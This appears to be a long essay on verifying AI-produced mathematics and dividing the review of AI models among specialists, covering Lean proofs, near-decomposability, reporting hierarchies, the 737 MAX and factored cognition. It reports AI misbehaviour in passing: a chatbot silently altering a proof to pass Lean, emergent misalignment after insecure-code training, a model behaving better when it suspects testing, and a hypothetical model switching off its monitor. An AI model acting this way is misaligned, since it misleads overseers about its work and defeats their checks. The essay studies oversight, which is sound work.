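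Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, told Spektrum that formalising a one-page textbook proof by hand takes several days or even weeks, even when Lean already has all the necessary concepts. AI has removed much of this work. In August 2026 a group of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic says people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a first attempt stalled because the agents lost track of the project, and that a second succeeded with a shared map of which theorem depends on which. That map is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

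Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself and told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The theorem and the ideas in its proof were already well understood, but it now takes less time to produce a version that a machine can check.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on problems that nobody had solved, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

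OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, changing proofs, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

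In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of OpenAI's manuscripts with Lean proofs at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable. He worries about the ones that no computer has checked, and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

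Opinions differ on how readable the manuscripts are. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought those he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era. These are first impressions from people who each looked at a few manuscripts. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 372 families at least one outside expert now understands.

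A Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is right, either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound the result, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, because it uses a different argument.

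They illustrate the general problem with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a written proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x−1)(x+1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x+1)(x−1)², without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the formal proof, which was valid, but the written proof was still wrong. An AI system that has to produce code that passes the check can use any valid proof of the theorem.

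Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result is fairly safe, but people trying to understand it are studying a paper that still needs ordinary refereeing.

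Lean cannot check whether a result is new or important. In August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean certificate. Experts who knew the literature read the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit.

### A proof that its author could not explain

The clearest case of checking a result without understanding it is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. At 400 lines an hour, the rate that suited Cisco's code reviewers, one person would need about 21 working years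 to read the code.

Lean users certified the proof the next day. Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof only nine days earlier, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

- Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before.
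- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- Does it prove that statement? Two separate tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

One of the checkers took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, according to Xataka. So the verification was very quick, and the number of people had little effect on its speed. Most of the volunteers repeated the same check, which increased confidence in the answer but did not produce it sooner.

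Repeating a check is worthwhile because Lean has had bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used one in September to get a bogus proof of the theorem past the checker. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Bugs like this may matter more when AI writes the proofs, because a system that tries very many ways to pass a check could find one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

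Almost nobody understands the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps in which he was not yet an expert. He warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

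### Proof as a social process

The institute's rules reflect an old view of what makes a proof convincing. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by hearing about it from colleagues, looking for holes, restating it in their own terms and using it in other work, rather than by following a chain of formal steps. Their confidence grows as the theorem survives this scrutiny and use. De Millo and his colleagues thought that formal proofs that programs work correctly would never earn the same trust, because they were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. They added that every specification begins as an informal idea, and that no formal proof can show that the specification captures that idea.

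The first argument has not held up in practice. A machine can check a dull proof as easily as an interesting one, and machine-checked software has proved reliable. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, by feeding them random programs. They found more than 300 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its stages, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. The social process has also fallen short. Referees were only 99% certain of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and a gap in the classification of finite simple groups remained for two decades.

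The second argument still holds. The volunteers who certified Alpöge's proof relied on a community of experts who had read the statement, argued about the definitions and built rival checkers. This social process concerned a short statement and some small programs, though, and was mostly finished before the proof arrived. De Millo and his colleagues also described fairly well how people come to understand a theorem. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, defended Alpöge on the ground that "now the work on RH can begin".

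### Claims about AI models

Dividing the checking works in these cases because everyone agrees beforehand on what the claim means and what counts as a valid step towards it. A contributor can then prove one lemma without judging the rest, and the lemmas together guarantee the theorem. Few claims about AI models have an agreed meaning and agreed rules for what counts as a valid step.

Reviewers checking the claim "this model will not deceive its users" would have to agree on what a model's purposes are and how to detect them, because deceiving someone usually means causing a false belief on purpose. A model might tell a user that a business plan is promising and, in another conversation, tell an investor that the same plan is weak. One reviewer might call that deception, another might call it flattery, and a third might say that the model has no settled opinion of the plan. Until they agree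 on a definition, splitting the conversations among a hundred people will produce a hundred sets of verdicts that nobody can properly combine.

The reviewers could choose a more precise claim, such as that the model contradicts the documents it has been given in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations from a given pool. If about 3,000 conversations drawn at random from that pool contain no contradiction, the reviewers can be 95% confident of the claim. This work divides almost perfectly, since a hundred people can check 30 conversations each. But a model can mislead people without contradicting a document, and the result applies only to conversations like those in the pool. If the model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is testing it, the claim can be true and users may still be deceived. The reviewers would then have verified a claim that only resembles the one they care about,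 much as OpenAI's Lean code proved a lemma that only resembled the intended one.

A formal proof could cover every input instead of a sample. A neural network is a precise mathematical function, and researchers have proved some properties of small ones, such as that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens, so a proof would have to use the structure of the network. AI systems may get better at finding such proofs, and the Riemann case suggests that even enormously long ones could be checked. But somebody would still have to write "deceive" as a formula, and experts would have to agree that it matches what people mean by the word.

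There are also no rules of inference for getting from separate test results to a general claim. A model that passes tests for deception in medicine, finance and programming may still be dishonest about law. Reviewers have to judge how much the results support the general claim, and there is no kernel to check their judgement. Researchers have proposed ways to judge such arguments in pieces, such as debates between AI systems, but these don't give the guarantee that Lean does.

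Some claims in AI oversight meet the condition. A developer might prove that its software won't let anyone switch off a monitor without a certain key, assuming the hardware works and the key stays secret. It could also use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the model it is releasing is the one the reviewers tested. Code with a precise specification and a machine-checked proof seems to be an exception to Bodkin and colleagues' claim that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless. If AI writes most of a company's code, proofs of this kind could save reviewers a lot of reading.

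Checking results without understanding them would save less of the work of understanding an AI model. A theorem covers every case it mentions, so if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were checked, mathematicians could rely on it for numbers nobody has examined, even before anyone could explain why it is true. A test of a model covers the cases tested and perhaps similar ones. To predict what the model will do in other cases, reviewers also need an explanation of its behavior.

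## Dividing a system among specialists

One person may never be able to explain everything an AI model does. Nobody can explain every part of an airliner either, so its makers give each part to a specialist. Dividing the review of a model this way saves time if each specialist can understand one part without learning much about the rest, and if somebody can then combine their explanations.

### Systems that come apart

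Herbert Simon's *The architecture of complexity* (1962) gives the standard account of why people can study some large systems one part at a time. It describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within a room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Someone who studies one room for an afternoon can therefore ignore the others. Over a week the other rooms matter, but one thermometer in each is enough.

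Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through a few totals or averages. An analyst can test for this by measuring how strongly each pair of elements interacts and then sorting the elements into groups. In a nearly decomposable system, all the strong interactions occur within groups, and interactions between groups stay below some small limit ε. Simon accepted that very few conceivable systems would pass this test, but he thought most complex systems in nature do. He also noted that most may seem to pass because complex systems without this structure "escape our observation and our understanding".

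Herbert Simon's example of a safe shows how much work dividing a problem into parts can save. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief trying combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Ten thieves could split the work and make about 50 attempts each. But if the dials don't click, ten specialists with one dial each will learn nothing, because nobody can test a dial on its own.

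Software engineers can design systems whose parts can be built and understood separately. Parnas (1971), in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. The usual way gave each programmer one step, such as reading the text, rearranging it or sorting it. Every step then relied on how the program stored the text, so a change to the storage meant rewriting almost everything. Parnas proposed instead that each part hide one design decision from the others, and that the parts interact only through a short list of agreed functions. A change to the storage would then affect only one part. This principle, known as information hiding, lets separate groups work with little communication and lets a newcomer study the program one part at a time.

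AI developers already divide their reviews by subject. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 has separate assessments of biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and the model's welfare. Outside specialist groups did some of the testing, including Apollo Research on deception and Eleos AI on welfare. A biologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work without knowing anything about network security. Each specialist therefore has less to learn and will probably notice more than a generalist would.

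### Few interactions, and known ones

This division works when the parts interact little and reviewers know about the interactions that do exist. Suppose a system has 100 elements, which reviewers sort into ten groups of ten. Only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of elements lie within a group, so specialists who each study one group cover 9% of the pairs. If an interaction between groups is on average a hundredth as strong as one within a group, the interactions the specialists ignore add up to a tenth of those they study. If it is a tenth as strong, the two totals are equal.

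Adding up strengths like this assumes that small causes have small effects. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls Simon's view "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across the parts are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) also treats nonlinearity as a problem for the idea, and notes that the 1962 paper doesn't discuss it. For example, two medicines that are harmless alone can kill someone who takes both, and testing each one separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal the danger.

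A pharmacist who knows about the interaction can print a warning on both packets. Similarly, engineers who know that two parts affect each other can write down what each part must guarantee, and the specialists on both sides can test those guarantees. A dangerous interaction that nobody knows about is much harder to handle, because it falls outside every specialist's part.

### Do neural networks come apart?

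Dividing the review by subject leaves the network itself undivided, since the biologist and the security specialist ask the same network different questions. No engineer designed the network's parts or specified what they must guarantee to each other. The network also lacks what Parnas called information hiding, because training adjusts all of its numbers together and, in most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a shared running record that every later layer can use.

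Researchers have still found components with distinct functions. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. One group of internal features represented Texas, and these led to others that produced the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. But in the same study, a feature that helped the model add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume. A specialist in the model's arithmetic would have had little reason to look at how it handled citations. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

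Other experiments found that training in one subject strongly affected a model's behavior in others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them to the user. The retrained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and some of its answers said that AI should enslave humanity. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, this effect disappeared. A code specialist would have found the security holes but would not have known that the same training had changed the model's answers to unrelated questions.

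Later that year OpenAI researchers found that much of this effect passed through a few internal features, one of which was normally active in text about morally dubious characters. Weakening that feature reduced the harmful answers. So one narrow change affected many subjects, but largely through features that reviewers can monitor. The researchers looked for these features only after others had noticed the strange behaviour.

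One specialist's finding can change how everyone else's results should be interpreted. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results on biology, hacking and deception may all be too favourable for the same reason.

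The rooms in Simon's example are independent over hours but not over days, and a similar time limit may apply to AI models. A model that answers one question about viruses uses little of what it knows about hacking, while an agent that works for a week on a large project may use all its abilities together. So separate reviews are probably more reliable for short answers than for long tasks.

Developers could make networks easier to divide. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Putting boundaries around an ordinary network takes fewer resources. For example, if a model has no access to other computers, its hacking skills matter less to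 the other specialists, as long as the boundary holds.

On this evidence, people can study parts of a neural network separately, but nobody has a list of the ways those parts interact.

### The argument for a bottleneck

People who doubt that specialists can shorten a review much can set out their case in four steps:

1. Approving a model requires a judgement of how its parts act together.
2. No specialist's report contains that judgement.
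3. Somebody therefore has to combine the reports.
4. One person or a small group can absorb only so much, which limits how well and how fast anyone can combine them.

If all four are true, hiring specialists shortens only the work that comes before the reports are combined.

A developer could reject the first step by setting a separate danger threshold for each subject and releasing a model if it fell below all of them. A clerk could then check that every specialist had signed off. Developers' safety policies work partly like this, and the rule is sensible when the harms are separate. A model that knows too little biology to help make a weapon will not learn enough by getting better at hacking.

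Thresholds are less safe when one relies on another. Suppose the security team accepts a model with strong hacking skills because monitoring would catch any misuse. Meanwhile, the deception team accepts that the model can sometimes evade monitoring, because it assumes the model couldn't do much damage. Each decision depends on an assumption that the other team has found to be false. Writing down all the assumptions and comparing them would expose the conflict. Somebody still has to do this, but it is much easier than understanding the whole model.

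The second step is weaker than it looks, because every test of a model's behaviour runs the whole network. A tester who gives an agent a realistic task sees its abilities acting together. A laboratory could also hire specialists in the interactions between subjects, but they would have difficulty choosing what to test, since ten subjects make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. To choose well, they would have to read what the other specialists had found, which would make them the people who combine the reports.

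### Can a group understand what no member does?

Perhaps no one person needs to combine the reports, if the group as a whole can understand the model. Hardwig (1985) discusses a similar question about knowledge in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argues that much of what we call scientific knowledge has the form "B knows that A knows that p", because researchers rely on colleagues' results that they lack the time and often the training to check. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community rather than to any one member.

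In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that experts depend on one another, but rejects Hardwig's claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence of their own, because an expert's word can itself be evidence. This reply helps a head of review who has to justify a decision, since she can have good grounds for believing a biologist whose tests she couldn't repeat.

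The head of review may still understand very little. Hardwig gives the example of someone who hears from a leading physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, but has no idea what a quark is. He also argues that a layman can raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are good. Whoever combines reports on biology, hacking and deception is a layman in at least two of those fields. If the specialists disagree about what a finding means, the head of review may have no good way to decide between them.

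An older case shows how much a group can achieve when most of its members understand little of the whole task. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony produced huge mathematical tables for the French government. A few eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others turned them into instructions, and 60 to 80 people, most of whom could only add and subtract, did the sums. Charles Babbage later used the project as his example of the division of mental labour. Shieber's *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* draws on Babbage to argue that the grounds for a belief can be spread across a group. But de Prony's method depended on a plan made by mathematicians who understood the whole calculation, and reviewers of a new AI model have no such plan.

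Several philosophers think that understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2009 that nobody can give understanding directly to another person, and that a teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is true includes abilities such as explaining it in your own words and working out what would follow in a similar case. A sentence from an expert does not usually give the listener those abilities.

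Kenneth Boyd replied in 2017 that hearing an explanation is sometimes enough to understand it, if the explanation is easy or the listener's background makes it easy. If an interpretability researcher reported that a model switched off a monitor because it treated anything that slowed its task as an obstacle, a head of review could probably work out that the model might also ignore a person who told it to wait. She could do less with a report that named 200 interacting features. The dispute therefore matters most for the hardest findings. Training the head of review in several fields would increase the number of findings that are easy for her.

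Sven Delarivière argued in 2020 that a group itself can sometimes count as understanding something. This is easier to accept if understanding consists of abilities. If a team of specialists can reliably predict what a model will do in untested cases, and can explain its predictions, it has the abilities that oversight needs, even if no member could do so alone. But even if group understanding is real, it may be slow, because somebody would have to put the case to the team, the right specialists would have to recognise that it concerned them, and they would have to confer before answering.

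### What Naur's programmers knew

The computer scientist Peter Naur had practical reasons to doubt that people can convey their understanding of a large system in reports. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two teams of compiler writers. Group A had written a good compiler for a programming language. Group B wanted to extend the language slightly and run it on another computer. Group B received the full program, notes on the code, written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A.

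Group B sent its plans for the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans ignored facilities that were built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The plans would have worked, but they were patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible under many additions, but it was no longer effective.

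Naur concluded that programmers build a theory of their program, by which he meant the ability to explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part and respond sensibly to requests for changes. In his view such a theory "has no inherent division into parts", and nobody can write it down completely, because it includes recognizing when a new situation resembles an old one. He considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, and he held that a new team cannot revive the theory from documents alone.

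If Naur is right, a head of review who only reads reports will not acquire the specialists' understanding. But his evidence is a few cases he had seen or heard about, with no controlled comparison. He also says that the arrangement with group A was effective. Group B produced the compiler it wanted, and beyond the documents it needed occasional access to people who already understood the design. This is a reason to let the people who combine findings question the specialists directly. Naur also speaks of a team possessing a theory, so he does not clearly oppose the idea of group understanding.

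Group A existed because people had designed the compiler. The staff who train a neural network know how they trained it, but they did not design the computations inside it. This is discouraging for AI oversight, because there may be nobody who can see at once that a reviewer's explanation misses the point.

### The cost of a reporting hierarchy

Simon noticed that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, and organisations usually handle this limit by having people report through layers of managers. Suppose 400 people review a model, and each lead can handle seven reports. The reviewers need 58 leads, who report to nine others, who report to two, who report to one. Each layer has to wait for the one below it, so if each takes two weeks to read, question and summarise what it receives, combining the reports takes eight weeks. In a 60-day review, that would leave only four days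 for the tests.

The table shows what happens if every reviewer writes ten pages and each layer passes on a tenth of what it reads.

| Layer | Leads | Pages each lead reads | Pages the whole layer passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 69 | 400 |
| 2 | 9 | 44 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The reviewers write 4,000 pages, and the decision-maker receives less than half a page, or one part in 10,000. If the leads chose what to keep at random, a given detail would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the top lead. If two details matter only in combination, and nobody below the top lead sees both, the chance that both reach the top lead would be one in a million.

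Leads do not choose details at random. If each lead recognises an important detail nine times out of ten, a single detail reaches the top lead 73% of the time, and both details of a pair do so 53% of the time. These figures assume that each detail looks important on its own. When neither does, as with a friendly reply that is worrying only when compared with a less friendly one, the figures for random selection may be more accurate.

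The delay grows slowly with the size of the team. Since each layer multiplies the number of people by up to seven, 4,000 reviewers would need only five layers and ten weeks. The delay also depends on details that a manager can change. A team of 343 would need three layers, so the last 57 of the 400 reviewers add two weeks. If each lead could handle eight reports, all 400 would fit under three layers. Leads would save more time if they received findings every day instead of waiting for finished reports.

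A laboratory could also do without the hierarchy. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, one person reading six hours a day would finish all 4,000 pages, at 400 words each, in about 19 working days. That is less than half the time the hierarchy takes, and no information is lost along the way. Several people could read everything in the same four weeks and then compare what they had noticed. This becomes impractical with longer reports, because at 100 pages per reviewer the reading would take about nine months. The reader also has to see which findings belong together, which is harder than reading them.

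Specialists who study strongly interacting parts should share a lead, who will read both reports in full and so see the connected details early. This applies near-decomposability to the organisation, and it again depends on knowing which parts interact. When a connection turns up higher in the hierarchy, a lead can ask the original reviewers for the details instead of relying on their summaries. The limit on what people can absorb is real, but it depends at least as much on the length of the reports and the arrangement of the teams as on the number of reviewers.

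### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification has long depended on dividing a system among specialists, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented failure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the United States to find out how the software had passed certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

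Boeing first designed MCAS to improve handling in certain high-speed turns. During flight tests, the company extended the software to low speeds to correct the aircraft's behaviour close to a stall. The safety assessment covered the software requirements up to Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Boeing thought high speed was the critical case and did not update the assessment. Its engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

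No document described MCAS as a whole. Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of those for the previous model, so the software's inputs, logic and connections to other systems were scattered among several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazards too late to influence the design, while the detailed safety analysis and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal records. Boeing took MCAS out of the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides on training was not fully aware of it.

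Boeing assumed that the crew would correct the aircraft's trim after each false activation, and reasoned that several activations would therefore be no worse than one. But the bad sensor that caused them could also set off other warnings, and Boeing had not fully assessed the combined workload for the crew. An analysis of combined failures looked only at the worst case for these sensors, with one lost and the other wrong. Engineers had already rated that case catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS, and it never examined the effects of a single wrong sensor.

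The case supports the first three steps of the argument. The rules required an assessment of the changed parts and whatever they affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. Each specialist's paper could be reasonable by itself, but the danger came from the combination of the new software, the sensor and the expected behaviour of the pilots.

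The crashes are weaker evidence for the last step, that combining findings exceeds what people can absorb. MCAS was a fairly small function. An engineer who had its final settings, its sensor input and the assumption about pilots on one page could probably have seen the danger. The 29-member review team met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks going through the certification documents, which was enough to reconstruct what had happened. But its members knew from the crashes which function to follow, whereas reviewers in 2016 would have had to pick it out from all the others.

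More reviewers might have helped in this case. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each aircraft programme. The office first kept control of the safety documents for MCAS and later handed them to Boeing. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not object to dividing an analysis among several documents, as long as they were well organised and somebody had analysed the function as a whole.

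Organisation, too, is only part of the explanation. The review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who certified the aircraft for the FAA. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A reviewer cannot combine information that someone withholds. Divided certification usually works well, however. The review's covering letter gives a recent worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

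### A measurement by 99 physicists

Hardwig's main example is a successful collaboration of 99 physicists, who measured in the early 1980s how often a beam of photons produced particles containing a charm quark. According to William Bugg, one of the participants, preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data about 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. The West Coast group did about a third of the analysis in 60 person-years. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, or several working lifetimes.

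Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. A few people who understood the data best wrote a three-and-a-half-page draft, and the team met to argue about the analysis methods and how to present the results. Bugg was confident in the team's measurements, though he expected another group to do better within three years.

Physicists can combine work on this scale because they agree in advance what they are measuring. Each group looked for the same kind of event and rejected doubtful cases by the same rules, so adding the groups' counts required little judgement. All 99 were also experimental particle physicists, which made it easier for one group to follow and question another's work. In 2015 two much larger collaborations at the CERN laboratory published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. They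 combined four measurements into one figure with an uncertainty of about 0.2%. Each measurement had a stated error, and the teams had worked out which sources of error the measurements shared.

AI reviewers can combine their results in much the same way when they count how often a model does some well-defined thing. But no formula can combine one team's report that a model seems evasive with another team's report that it seems eager to please.

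Physicists can also check a combined result against well-tested theories. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Many specialists had checked their own parts of the experiment. Few physicists believed the result, because it contradicted relativity, and early the next year the team traced most of the error to a badly connected optical cable in the timing system. Reviewers of an AI model have no comparably well-tested theory they could use to tell that they have combined their findings wrongly.

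## Judging a large question through small pieces

A head of review, a reporting hierarchy and the physicists' drafting team all depend on somebody who takes in the whole result. Factored judgement is a more ambitious proposal that does without that person. People answer a large question by answering many small ones, and each judge sees only a part. The research organisation Ought (2018), which called the idea factored cognition, wanted to know whether difficult questions could be split into small pieces for workers "who don't know the big picture". If so, reviewers could reach a sound verdict on an AI system that none of them understands, and a thousand reviewers might be much faster than ten.

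### A tree of questions

Suppose a 300-page report concludes that a new model will leave its monitors on during long tasks, and a laboratory wants to know whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. The worker who receives this question has only ten minutes, so she divides it into smaller questions. Do the tests cover the kinds of task the model will do? Did the monitors stay on in every test? If both are true, does the conclusion follow? The worker who gets the question about coverage asks for a list of the tests and a list of the planned uses, and then asks whether every planned use has a matching test. Whoever compares the lists needn't know that they concern AI. The answers go back to the workers who asked for them, and each worker uses them to answer his or her own question.

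If every question splits into five and the splitting stops after four levels, the tree ends in 625 questions that can be answered directly. The 156 questions above them each take one turn to split and another to answer. The total is 937 ten-minute turns, or about 156 hours of work. Working in parallel, 625 workers could finish in nine rounds, or 90 minutes. A report five times as long would need one more level and five times as many workers, but only 20 more minutes.

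This method sends the questions down first, so a worker at the bottom knows what to look for, whereas people in a reporting hierarchy pass up whatever they think is important. But the method works only if each small question makes sense without the rest, and if correct small answers combine into a correct large one. It would also lose most of its speed on an inherently serial problem, where nobody can ask the next question until the previous one has an answer.

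### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which 103 volunteers took turns working on programming puzzles between September and November 2018. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler and needed both some mathematics and a short program. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone who had seen none of the work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

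The 41 players in the longest chain spent almost seven hours in total on one puzzle. They made good progress, but a line that mishandled the first digit of a number stayed in the program to the end. The puzzle was too complicated for a newcomer to find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

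The relay shows that ramp-up can take up a worker's whole turn, but it is a weak test of factored judgement. Players worked one after another, so adding more of them could not have saved time. They were also new to the method, only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Ought's experiments in 2019 used trees of separate questions instead.

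### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that the expert was either at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 of them true.

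Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges had subclaims and quotations, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. It rejected most true claims, but a claim it accepted was probably true. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the pass mark after seeing the data. Under three other settings, its accuracy was between 55% and 67%. Judges also gave very different estimates for the same step.

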